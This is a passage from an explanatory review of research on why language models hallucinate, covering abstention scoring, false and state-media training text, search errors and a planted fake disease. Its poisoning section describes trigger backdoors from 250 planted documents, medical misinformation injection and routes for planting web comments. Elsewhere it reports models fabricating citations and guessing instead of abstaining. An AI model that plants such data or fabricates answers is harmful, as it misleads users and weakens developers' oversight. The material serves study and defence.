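(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Giving partial credit of *t* for abstaining and no credit for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

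Kalai and colleagues also propose that tests state their scoring rule in each question, which they call an "open rubric". A question might end with a note that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. Without such a note, no imperfect model can score best under every penalty, because the heavier the penalty, the more often a model should abstain. When the rule is stated, one model can adjust to each penalty. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, since separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

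They tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. They also added a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell below shows the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy only, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
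|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but it improved every model's score when there was a penalty. Stating the rule alone also raised every score, which suggests that the models could adjust their guessing when they had a reason to. But they did not adjust enough to beat a program that always abstained, since all four scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9.

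When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the abstaining step with one that picked the better of the two answers. The safeguard also improved scores slightly in that case, but the substitution makes the gain less impressive.

Penalising errors also changes how newer systems rank. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of financial research tasks, scored systems with and without a deduction for hallucinated claims. With the deduction, a system running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from first place to fourth and one running GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first, although systems in neighbouring places may not differ significantly.

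None of these experiments involved training a model under the new rules, so they show that open rubrics change which model or safeguard looks best, but not yet that they make chatbots more truthful. Users also rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so a chatbot would have to infer that a mistake about a lift's maximum load is worse than one about an acronym. And grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores that real answers can hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

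### Can better data or worse calibration prevent made-up facts?

OpenAI says hallucination is avoidable in principle. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Web search can fill some gaps in a model's training text, but when a search finds nothing, grading that marks answers only as right or wrong still rewards a guess.

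Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model, calibrated or not, will almost certainly hallucinate if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. They say such a model "innovates". They worked with an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, which leaves out users' questions.

They show that if at most one in a million of the statements missing from the training text is true, then with 99 percent probability, at least 99.99 percent of the new statements the model produces are false. More training text does not help if the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

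The theory's conclusion is severe because it assumes that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic or grammar, where a model can use patterns to write new sentences that are correct. The theory also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it. Das and Srivastava tested small models on customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rose together, but their judges only decided whether a text could pass as a review, not whether its claims were true. They suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination without preventing innovation.

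The result is compatible with OpenAI's example, since a program that only looks up stored answers never innovates. But it makes the example less reassuring, because people use chatbots largely for text nobody has written before. For facts without a pattern, bad calibration alone doesn't prevent false statements, and a model has to abstain or get the fact from somewhere else.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses a different mathematical model. An opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string in the language that the opponent has not yet shown. Earlier work had proved that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors if the collection is countable, meaning its languages could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so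 on.

Panigrahi and colleagues studied larger collections. For every error rate above zero, they constructed a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. In another collection, the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. Some tasks therefore have a minimum error rate that no algorithm can beat. But we can conclude little about birthdays or chatbots from these proofs, because they don't let the algorithm abstain or consider how frequently facts appear. They neither confirm nor contradict the singleton bound.

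### Can a model abstain at the right moments?

Changing the grading will help only if a model can tell, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), subtitled a "structural rebuttal" of OpenAI's thesis, argues that it can't. On this view, a language model handles patterns of words and has no way to detect that an answer has no factual basis, so rewarding abstention would only teach it to produce "I don't know" in contexts like those where the phrase earned a reward.

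The SimpleQA results count against the strong version of this objection. When the prompt included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent of questions, but its correct answers rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 percent. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers can have been right, compared with 43 percent of the answers it gave without that instruction. The model had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Whether this counts as knowledge or as a learned pattern makes little difference to a reader who would otherwise have received a false answer.

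Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal inside ten small open models. They measured whether a model, before producing its first word, leaned towards an answer or towards a phrase such as "I don't know". When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the model leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. But the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

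Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program on the models' internal signals, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The models therefore contained useful information that did not reach their answers. But the unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document. The signal may be weaker for questions that do have an answer, such as the date of an obscure person's birthday.

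It is also unclear whether rewards cause the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 percent before post-training and 56.7 percent after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models, but lowered it in the three base models of the original experiment.

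We would expect this if post-training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they could not supply. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven". A direct test would train models that differ only in their penalties for wrong answers. Neither Naboulsi nor Kalai and colleagues did this.

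## How do errors and bias in training data reach the answers?

A model trained only on true statements would still make up facts, and real training text also contains falsehoods, one-sided accounts and outdated facts. Pretraining fits a model to false sentences in the same way as true ones. If 70 of every 100 passages about an event give the wrong cause, a well-calibrated model assigns that cause a probability of about 70 percent when it writes a similar passage. Software that always picks the most likely continuation would then give the wrong cause every time.

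The preceding words can change these odds. A chatbot is more likely to write what police reports usually contain after an opening that resembles one, and what Chinese text usually contains after a question in Chinese.

### How much of the training text is false?

In *AutoData* (2026), a paper on better ways to select training text, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check 4.48 million documents for factual errors. The documents came from ClimbMix, a collection of English web text that the chipmaker Nvidia had already filtered. The model found no clear error in 72 percent of them, and an average of 0.35 errors per document. If the sample is typical, the full collection of 553 million documents contains more than 190 million such errors.

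The count is a rough estimate. The model was told to list only errors it was confident about, which lowers the count, but language models also flag correct sentences, which raises it. GPT-5.4 caught 52 percent of the sentences that contained errors in a test on news text in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), and only 41 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

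Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, traced one false story from social media to a model's answers. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained versions of the model Qwen3.5 on neutral text alone, on neutral text mixed with 100 passages from the posts, or on neutral text mixed with corrected versions of those passages. They then asked each version for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

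In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson. Models trained on the corrected posts made the claim in 3 of 36 answers, and those trained on neutral text in 1 of 36. Most of the requests that produced the claim had not mentioned arson. The models often repeated the story without the false figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed those answers. The passages made up 1.76 percent of the added text, a far larger share than a single rumour would have in a web-sized collection. The experiment therefore shows that false posts can change answers, but it does not measure how often they do so in commercial chatbots.

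### Facts that change

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of outdated answer that look alike to a reader. In the first, the model names the person who held a post when its training text ended, which would fit the answers that named Francis as pope. In the second, it names someone who had already left the post by then. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training text ends in September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club before September 2022, and the right answer was Luis Enrique.

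Newer training text would help with the first error but might not help with the second. When a team changes coach, the old text stays in the training data, and years of match reports about the previous coach may outweigh a few months of reports about the new one. A recent cut-off date therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are current up to that date.

### State media in Chinese training text

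The best evidence that one-sided text produces one-sided answers comes from six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Chinese app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They call both sets "state-coordinated media".

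In the first study, researchers searched for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). They set the threshold for a match at only 0.2 because web pages also contain advertisements and menus. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

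Documents that matched state-coordinated text were about 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio overstates the difference, because it counts copies of state-coordinated text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on most of the material.

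Companies don't publish their training text, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had probably seen the phrases in training, though this alone does not show that the phrases affected their political answers.

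The third study tested cause and effect by changing the training text. The researchers further trained versions of Llama-2-13b, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web text. Every version then received the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to political questions with those of a version that had received only the post-training.

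After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than before almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country", while the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents still called it autocratic.

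This experiment shows that scripted news can cause a slant, and that its effect is larger than that of Chinese text in general. The size of the effect may differ in commercial models, because here the scripted articles came after all the other pretraining text, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese training text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons about China, but in only 52.8 percent of comparisons about other subjects,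 which is about what guessing would produce.

With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, higher than for the smaller GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet. The fifth study found the same tendency with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The two prompts differed only in language, so the language must have caused the difference in the answers. The reason is less certain. Chinese writers with no connection to the state may also write more warmly about China than English-language writers do, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language. The third study makes state media a plausible explanation, but nobody outside the companies can test this by removing the state-coordinated text from GPT-4o's training data and comparing the answers.

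The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. In countries where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways that could also explain it, including how much text their citizens put online. Two checks weaken some alternative explanations. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison, and it appeared for questions about the country itself but not for questions about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern also isn't confined to retired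 models, since the researchers found it again when they repeated the audit with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries (Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*).

Governments that control their media can influence chatbots' answers without planning to. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, cautions that the results are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind.

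The 75.3 percent also measures favourability, not accuracy, because the assistants chose the answer that reflected more positively on its subject. An answer might be favourable simply because it leaves out the imprisonment of critics. English-language text has its own slants, so the comparison shows how much the two answers differ, not how far either is from a neutral account. A user who asks a political question in two languages may notice that something is missing from one answer, but will need other sources to tell which is closer to the truth.

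### How few planted documents are enough?

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to influence a model by planting text in its training data, which researchers call "poisoning". For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. At every size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens (words or pieces of words).

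These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A false fact is probably harder to plant, because true statements elsewhere in the training text contradict it, whereas nothing there contradicts what the models learn about a made-up trigger. The false fact also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B received further training on different numbers of documents about each of 40 false facts. The "belief rate", a measure of how far the model accepted the facts, rose from 8 percent with one document per fact to 28 percent with 100, but only to 32 percent with 500.

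Even a very small amount of medical misinformation in training data has had a measurable effect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8 percent, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on those scores would not have noticed the problem.

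According to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a Llama 2 model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. The estimate assumes that the planted share must stay at 0.001 percent as the training text grows. If the finding about a constant number of documents also holds for medical facts, far fewer articles would be enough.

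An attacker must also get the documents into the training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this with comments planted under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages in a large web crawl. In a simulation, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters for training text. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13 percent per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training text. This would be a lot of work for a person but is feasible for a program that posts automatically.

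A direct question also may not show how much a planted fact affects a model's other answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one 96 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

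Two small models trained on half as many false statements also switched to planted answers in games involving facts that passed the direct test. Those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which one model switched from the right capital to the planted one, and 12 of 18 in the other.

### What can developers correct?

Developers already filter web text before training, but mostly for its form. The filters in the simulation by Graf and colleagues checked features such as length, repetition, language and general quality. They rejected about 95 percent of the pages with planted comments and nearly the same share of pages with ordinary comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite the text. Rewriting removed most planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning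 of LLMs* (2024) that a fluent falsehood has none of the defects that filters for form look for. There are also too many documents for people to check by hand.

A language model could check every sentence instead, but deleting the sentences it flagged would also remove many correct ones. At the accuracy GPT-5.4 achieved on news text, this would remove 52 of every 100 false sentences, along with about 75 correct ones. In text with fewer errors, correct sentences would probably make up an even larger share of the deletions. Such a check also cannot remove a statement that is true today and will be false next year.

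A developer can try to reduce slant by giving some sources less weight and others more, but this requires other text to use. Waight and colleagues point out that censorship removes criticism from the web, while state-owned outlets often publish for free and independent newspapers put up paywalls or sue to keep their articles out of training data. A company could also translate every question into English without users seeing it. The answers would then no longer differ by language, but this would only hide the influence of the training text.

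Post-training can weaken the effect of planted text. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After post-training on clean examples, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of the shift towards the favoured company, and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 percent. This is encouraging for larger models, but the effect does not always fade. Zhang and colleagues planted false comparisons in 0.1 percent of the training text, and after two rounds of post-training a 7-billion-parameter model still answered that Texas is smaller than California. The slant in the Llama experiment also survived post-training in English.

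Correcting a specific falsehood works better for direct questions about it than for other tasks that depend on the same fact. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on the true capitals, the models answered correctly again, but their choices in the card game did not fully recover. Developers must also know about a falsehood before they can correct it, and they are more likely to know about a famous myth than a wrong date on an obscure web page.

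Even a perfect error filter would leave the model guessing at facts that appear rarely or never in its training text. A crude filter could make the guessing worse by removing true statements along with the errors. Dropping every ClimbMix document in which Gemini found an error would remove 28 percent of the documents. More birthdays, book titles and court cases would then appear only once in the training text, or not at all.

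## How do errors enter through web search and retrieved documents?

A chatbot that searches the web can answer questions about facts missing from its training text, such as an obscure birthday or this morning's news. Its answer depends on which pages the search finds and how the model uses them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on same-day news. In more than 70 percent of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had relied on a page that gave different details.

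### From a question to a cited answer

When a chatbot searches the web, an error can enter at any step or decision. According to Western University's *Using Web Search and Memory Functions to Make Your Chatbot Experience Safer*, the chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, runs it in a search engine, opens the documents and uses them to write an answer. The system must also decide whether to search at all, which passages to give the model and which links to attach.

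Chatbots are inconsistent about when they use their search tools, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Without a search, the model answers from its training text, which may be more than a year old.

If the system does search, the wording of the query affects what it finds. A query that leaves out a date can bring back pages about a different event, and an English query written for a Hindi question will mostly bring back English pages. The search engine may then rank the best page far down the list or leave it out. The BBC, for example, restricts automated collection of its pages and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restrictions, so a chatbot may have to get a BBC story from another outlet.

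Next, software selects or condenses passages for the model to read. This step can produce a false statement that appears on no web page. In *Conversion problems in AI web search*, Durner asked the model Kimi K3 "Who is Nils Durner?" and it credited Durner with a patent on peer-to-peer networks that Durner does not hold. Durner's public research profile lists a withdrawn patent application and an academic paper, both from 2008. The search tool had merged the two entries before the model saw them, so a better model might have given the same wrong answer.

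The model can also misinterpret good sources when it writes the answer. Suzgun and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet about the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*. Claude found two sources that put it at less than five million dollars, one of which specified Canadian dollars, and a third that put it at about $3.6 million. It chose 3.6 million Canadian dollars because that figure seemed the most specific. The BBC's article gives $3.6 million as the American equivalent of five million Canadian dollars, so Claude probably confused the two currencies.

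Finally, the system attaches citations, which may not support the text or show which page they lead to. In this test, Gemini's citations were redirect addresses, so readers couldn't see the source until they clicked.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from each service's articles, each with one right answer and four wrong ones. The questions were about details such as a figure, a date or a place. All six chatbots answered them the same day with search on. Every model's training text ended before the test began, so none could have learned the day's news in training.

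The 2,100 questions produced 12,600 answers, of which 88.1 percent were correct.

| Model | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it also wrote the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 means little. GPT-5 scored ten points below Grok 4, which is too large a gap to explain by who wrote the questions.

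These scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy in ordinary use, because users don't normally supply a list of possible answers. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked the chatbots one day's questions with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with options to about 70 percent without them. Three language models graded the answers given without options, and their overall results differed by less than one point. The chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

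However, the free-form answers marked wrong included replies in which a chatbot admitted that it could not find the information, as well as false statements. The multiple-choice options also occasionally made an answer worse. GPT-5 found reports that 50,000 people had left a flooded Moroccan city, but that figure was not among the options, so it chose 10,000. The BBC's figure was about 180,000.

Much of the chatbots' accuracy came from search. On the English questions, models that scored 89 to 97 percent with search scored 51 to 61 percent without it. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Two facts help explain how models without search could score above 50 percent on events they had never read about: random guessing would score 20 percent, and many questions concerned a new development in a familiar story. If a model guessed at random whenever it did not know,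 a score of 57 percent would mean that it knew or could work out about 46 percent of the answers (0.46 + 0.2 × 0.54 ≈ 0.57).

### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the wrong answers into eight categories.

| Type of error | Answers | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The search found little or nothing relevant |
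| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | The chatbot used a related page with different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | The chatbot found the right information but garbled its final choice |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | The model put its own reasoning or beliefs above the evidence |
| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation |
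| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | The model misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | The model dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed" |

When a search failed, some chatbots guessed instead of abstaining. Asked when a town councillor in British Columbia had confirmed that his wife was safe after a school shooting, Gemini 3 Pro inferred a time of about 15:30 from reports of how long the school had been locked down. According to the BBC, he heard nothing until after 17:00.

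Errors are harder to judge when sources disagree. A question based on a BBC Hindi article asked what percentage of the world's working merchant seafarers are Indian. The article put the figure at 7 percent, while English-language maritime sources put it at 10 to 12 percent. GPT-5 answered approximately ten percent and cited a website. The model took the number from a source, so this is not a hallucination. The question did not mention the BBC, and the sources differ in scope and date, so a curious user would have no reason to prefer 7 percent without finding out which seafarers each source had counted.

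The test's error rate of about 12 percent therefore measures disagreement with a BBC article, which is not always the same as being wrong. Other answers in this category were more clearly wrong. One gave a figure for crude oil imports in reply to a question about all imports. In a few cases, the chatbot's answer may have been more careful than the article. The BBC reported that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* had averaged "about six million viewers". Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season, chose five million, and was marked wrong.

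The categories are approximate as well. All three judges agreed on only 54.5 percent of the errors. On 141 errors, each judge chose a different category, and a fixed order of priority decided which one was used. The paper gives two different lists of the judges, but Gemini 3 Pro is on both, so one of the tested chatbots helped to classify the errors. No person checked a sample of the classifications. The judges could easily have confused a search that found nothing useful with one that found the wrong page, but misclassification is much less likely to explain why these two categories together contain 1,071 errors and misreadings of the right source only 49.

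Suzgun and colleagues conclude that better search would reduce errors more than better models would, though they acknowledge that the two are hard to separate because the model writes the query and chooses among the results. Their finding suggests that a reader should look for mistakes in the choice of source, since an answer may match its source and still be wrong if the source concerns another year, place or group.

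Searches outside this test will often be harder. BBC pages are unusually easy to find, and other outlets carried many of the same facts. Claude never cited the BBC but still answered 90.4 percent of the questions correctly. A chatbot asked about a council meeting that only one local newspaper covered would have fewer chances to find the answer.

### Why Hindi came last

Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi. The average was 79.3 percent, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 percent in the other five languages. GPT-4o mini did especially badly, but the other chatbots still made 19.6 errors a day in Hindi and no more than 9.6 in any other language.

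The models wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to search. They argue that chatbots failed to find the Hindi article and answered from English pages on the same subject, as with the seafarers. As evidence, they note that when answering Hindi questions, chatbots cited English Wikipedia (3.1 percent of citations) more often than any Hindi news outlet, including the leading one, Aaj Tak (2.2 percent).

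This evidence is weaker than it looks, because such small shares for single sites do not show whether English pages outnumbered Hindi pages overall. English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, and chatbots did nearly as well in those languages as in English. A better clue is that Grok 4 cited BBC pages about eight or nine times a day in each of the other languages but only about twice a day in Hindi, which suggests that the Hindi articles were harder to find.

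The choice of subjects and the location of the servers probably widened the gap. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots did worse on these subjects in every language. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Hindi answers were still less accurate when the researchers compared only questions about education. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, so a user in India might get better results.

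### More citations did not mean more accuracy

The researchers instructed all six chatbots to cite their sources. GPT-5 included at least one link in 97.8 percent of its answers, the second-highest rate, but came fifth in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7 percent, and came third in accuracy. The chatbots' rankings for citation rate and accuracy were weakly correlated (0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

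Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship between supplying links and accuracy. The comparison also can't show whether a given chatbot is more reliable when it cites something. But anyone who had chosen GPT-5 over Gemini 3 Pro because GPT-5 supplied links more often would have received more wrong answers.

The choice of chatbot also affects whose reporting a user reads. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2 percent. Suzgun and colleagues caution that the difference may reflect how far each company respects the BBC's restrictions rather than how well its search works.

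### An invented disease

A search can work as intended and still return a false page. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

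The team made the hoax easy to recognise. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one preprint included the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

Chatbots nevertheless presented the disease as real. In April 2024, Copilot called it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Perplexity put its prevalence at one in 90,000, NDTV reported. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to descriptions of symptoms.

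Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text gets into training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes planting the made-up disease's name where Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages used for training, would collect it. In *Bixonimania*, aicentral states that the preprints entered training data and led to the chatbots' answers.

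The first answers are unlikely to have come from training on the planted pages. The blog posts appeared in March 2024 and the first preprint in late April. Developers need months to turn training text into a finished product, and the six models that Suzgun and colleagues tested came out roughly 7 to 17 months after their training text ended. A chatbot available in April 2024 had almost certainly not trained on text only weeks old, so it must have found the planted pages through search or built its answer from the user's own words.

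| Claim | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2024: a rare condition | Search | The text was only weeks old, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing |
| Gemini, April 2024: caused by blue light | Search, unless the question mentioned blue light | The cause matches the planted text |
| ChatGPT, April 2024: the user's symptoms may fit | Search or the user's wording | The text was too new for training |
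| Perplexity: one person in 90,000 | Search for the disease, unknown for the number | Perplexity answers from live web pages, but the model may have made up the number |
| ChatGPT, 2025: a possible diagnosis for sore eyes | Search or training | Newer models could have trained on the planted pages |

By 2025, a chatbot could have picked up the hoax from either its training text or a web search. GPT-5's training text, for instance, ended in September 2024, several months after the hoax appeared. Asking a model about the symptoms with search switched off, and without naming the disease, would help to tell which source was responsible. If the model still suggested bixonimania, it had probably learned about it in training.

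Misleading a chatbot through search takes far fewer planted documents than doing so through its training data. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to poison a model in training, whereas Osmanovic Thunström's team published four about "bixonimania". Since the word was new, a search for it could find little else. Better ranking would not have helped, because no reliable page about the disease existed.

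Searching by symptoms gave some protection because there are many reliable pages about sore eyes. Scientific American reports that when Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms to a chatbot, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after the researcher had ruled out other conditions.

It is less clear why the joke acknowledgements and the preprint's admission did not stop the chatbots. The search tool may have passed on only the title and abstract, which would have left these warnings out. Or the warnings may have reached the model but influenced its answer less than the medical style did. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* quotes the researcher Omar, who found that hallucination rates rise when a text reads as if a doctor had written it.

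A paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, later cited one of the hoax preprints as evidence of an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after Nature contacted it. Until then, a chatbot could find blog posts, preprints and a journal article that seemed to agree, although all of them depended on the same invention. Someone checking a claim therefore needs to trace where it came from, not just count the pages that support it.

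Other subjects can also lack reliable pages. A new rumour may circulate for hours or days before anyone publishes a correction, and governments can flood the web with a story that few independent outlets cover, as with some of the falsehoods that NPR and NewsGuard tested. The shortage may end with the first correction, as it did for the fake picture of an aircraft window that Full Fact checked. For an obscure person or product, a correction may never appear, and a chatbot that finds only pages of unknown origin would do better to say their origin is unknown or decline to answer.

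### When memory and documents disagree

A fixed rule to always prefer retrieved documents, or always prefer what the model learned in training, will give the wrong answer in some cases. If a search returns a page about bixonimania, the model should rely on its medical knowledge instead of the page. But it should use a recent news report about Pope Leo even if its training text names Francis as pope.

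Suzgun and colleagues found 123 answers in which a model had relied on its own reasoning or prior beliefs over the evidence it retrieved. These made up 21.2 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, but less than 10 percent of each other model's. Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, so its share was only about 28 of its 2,100 answers.

A model can also improve on a source by overriding it. A BBC article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 kilometres), but the standard figure is 4,096 kilometres. A model that gave the standard figure was marked wrong, though its answer was more exact than the article's.

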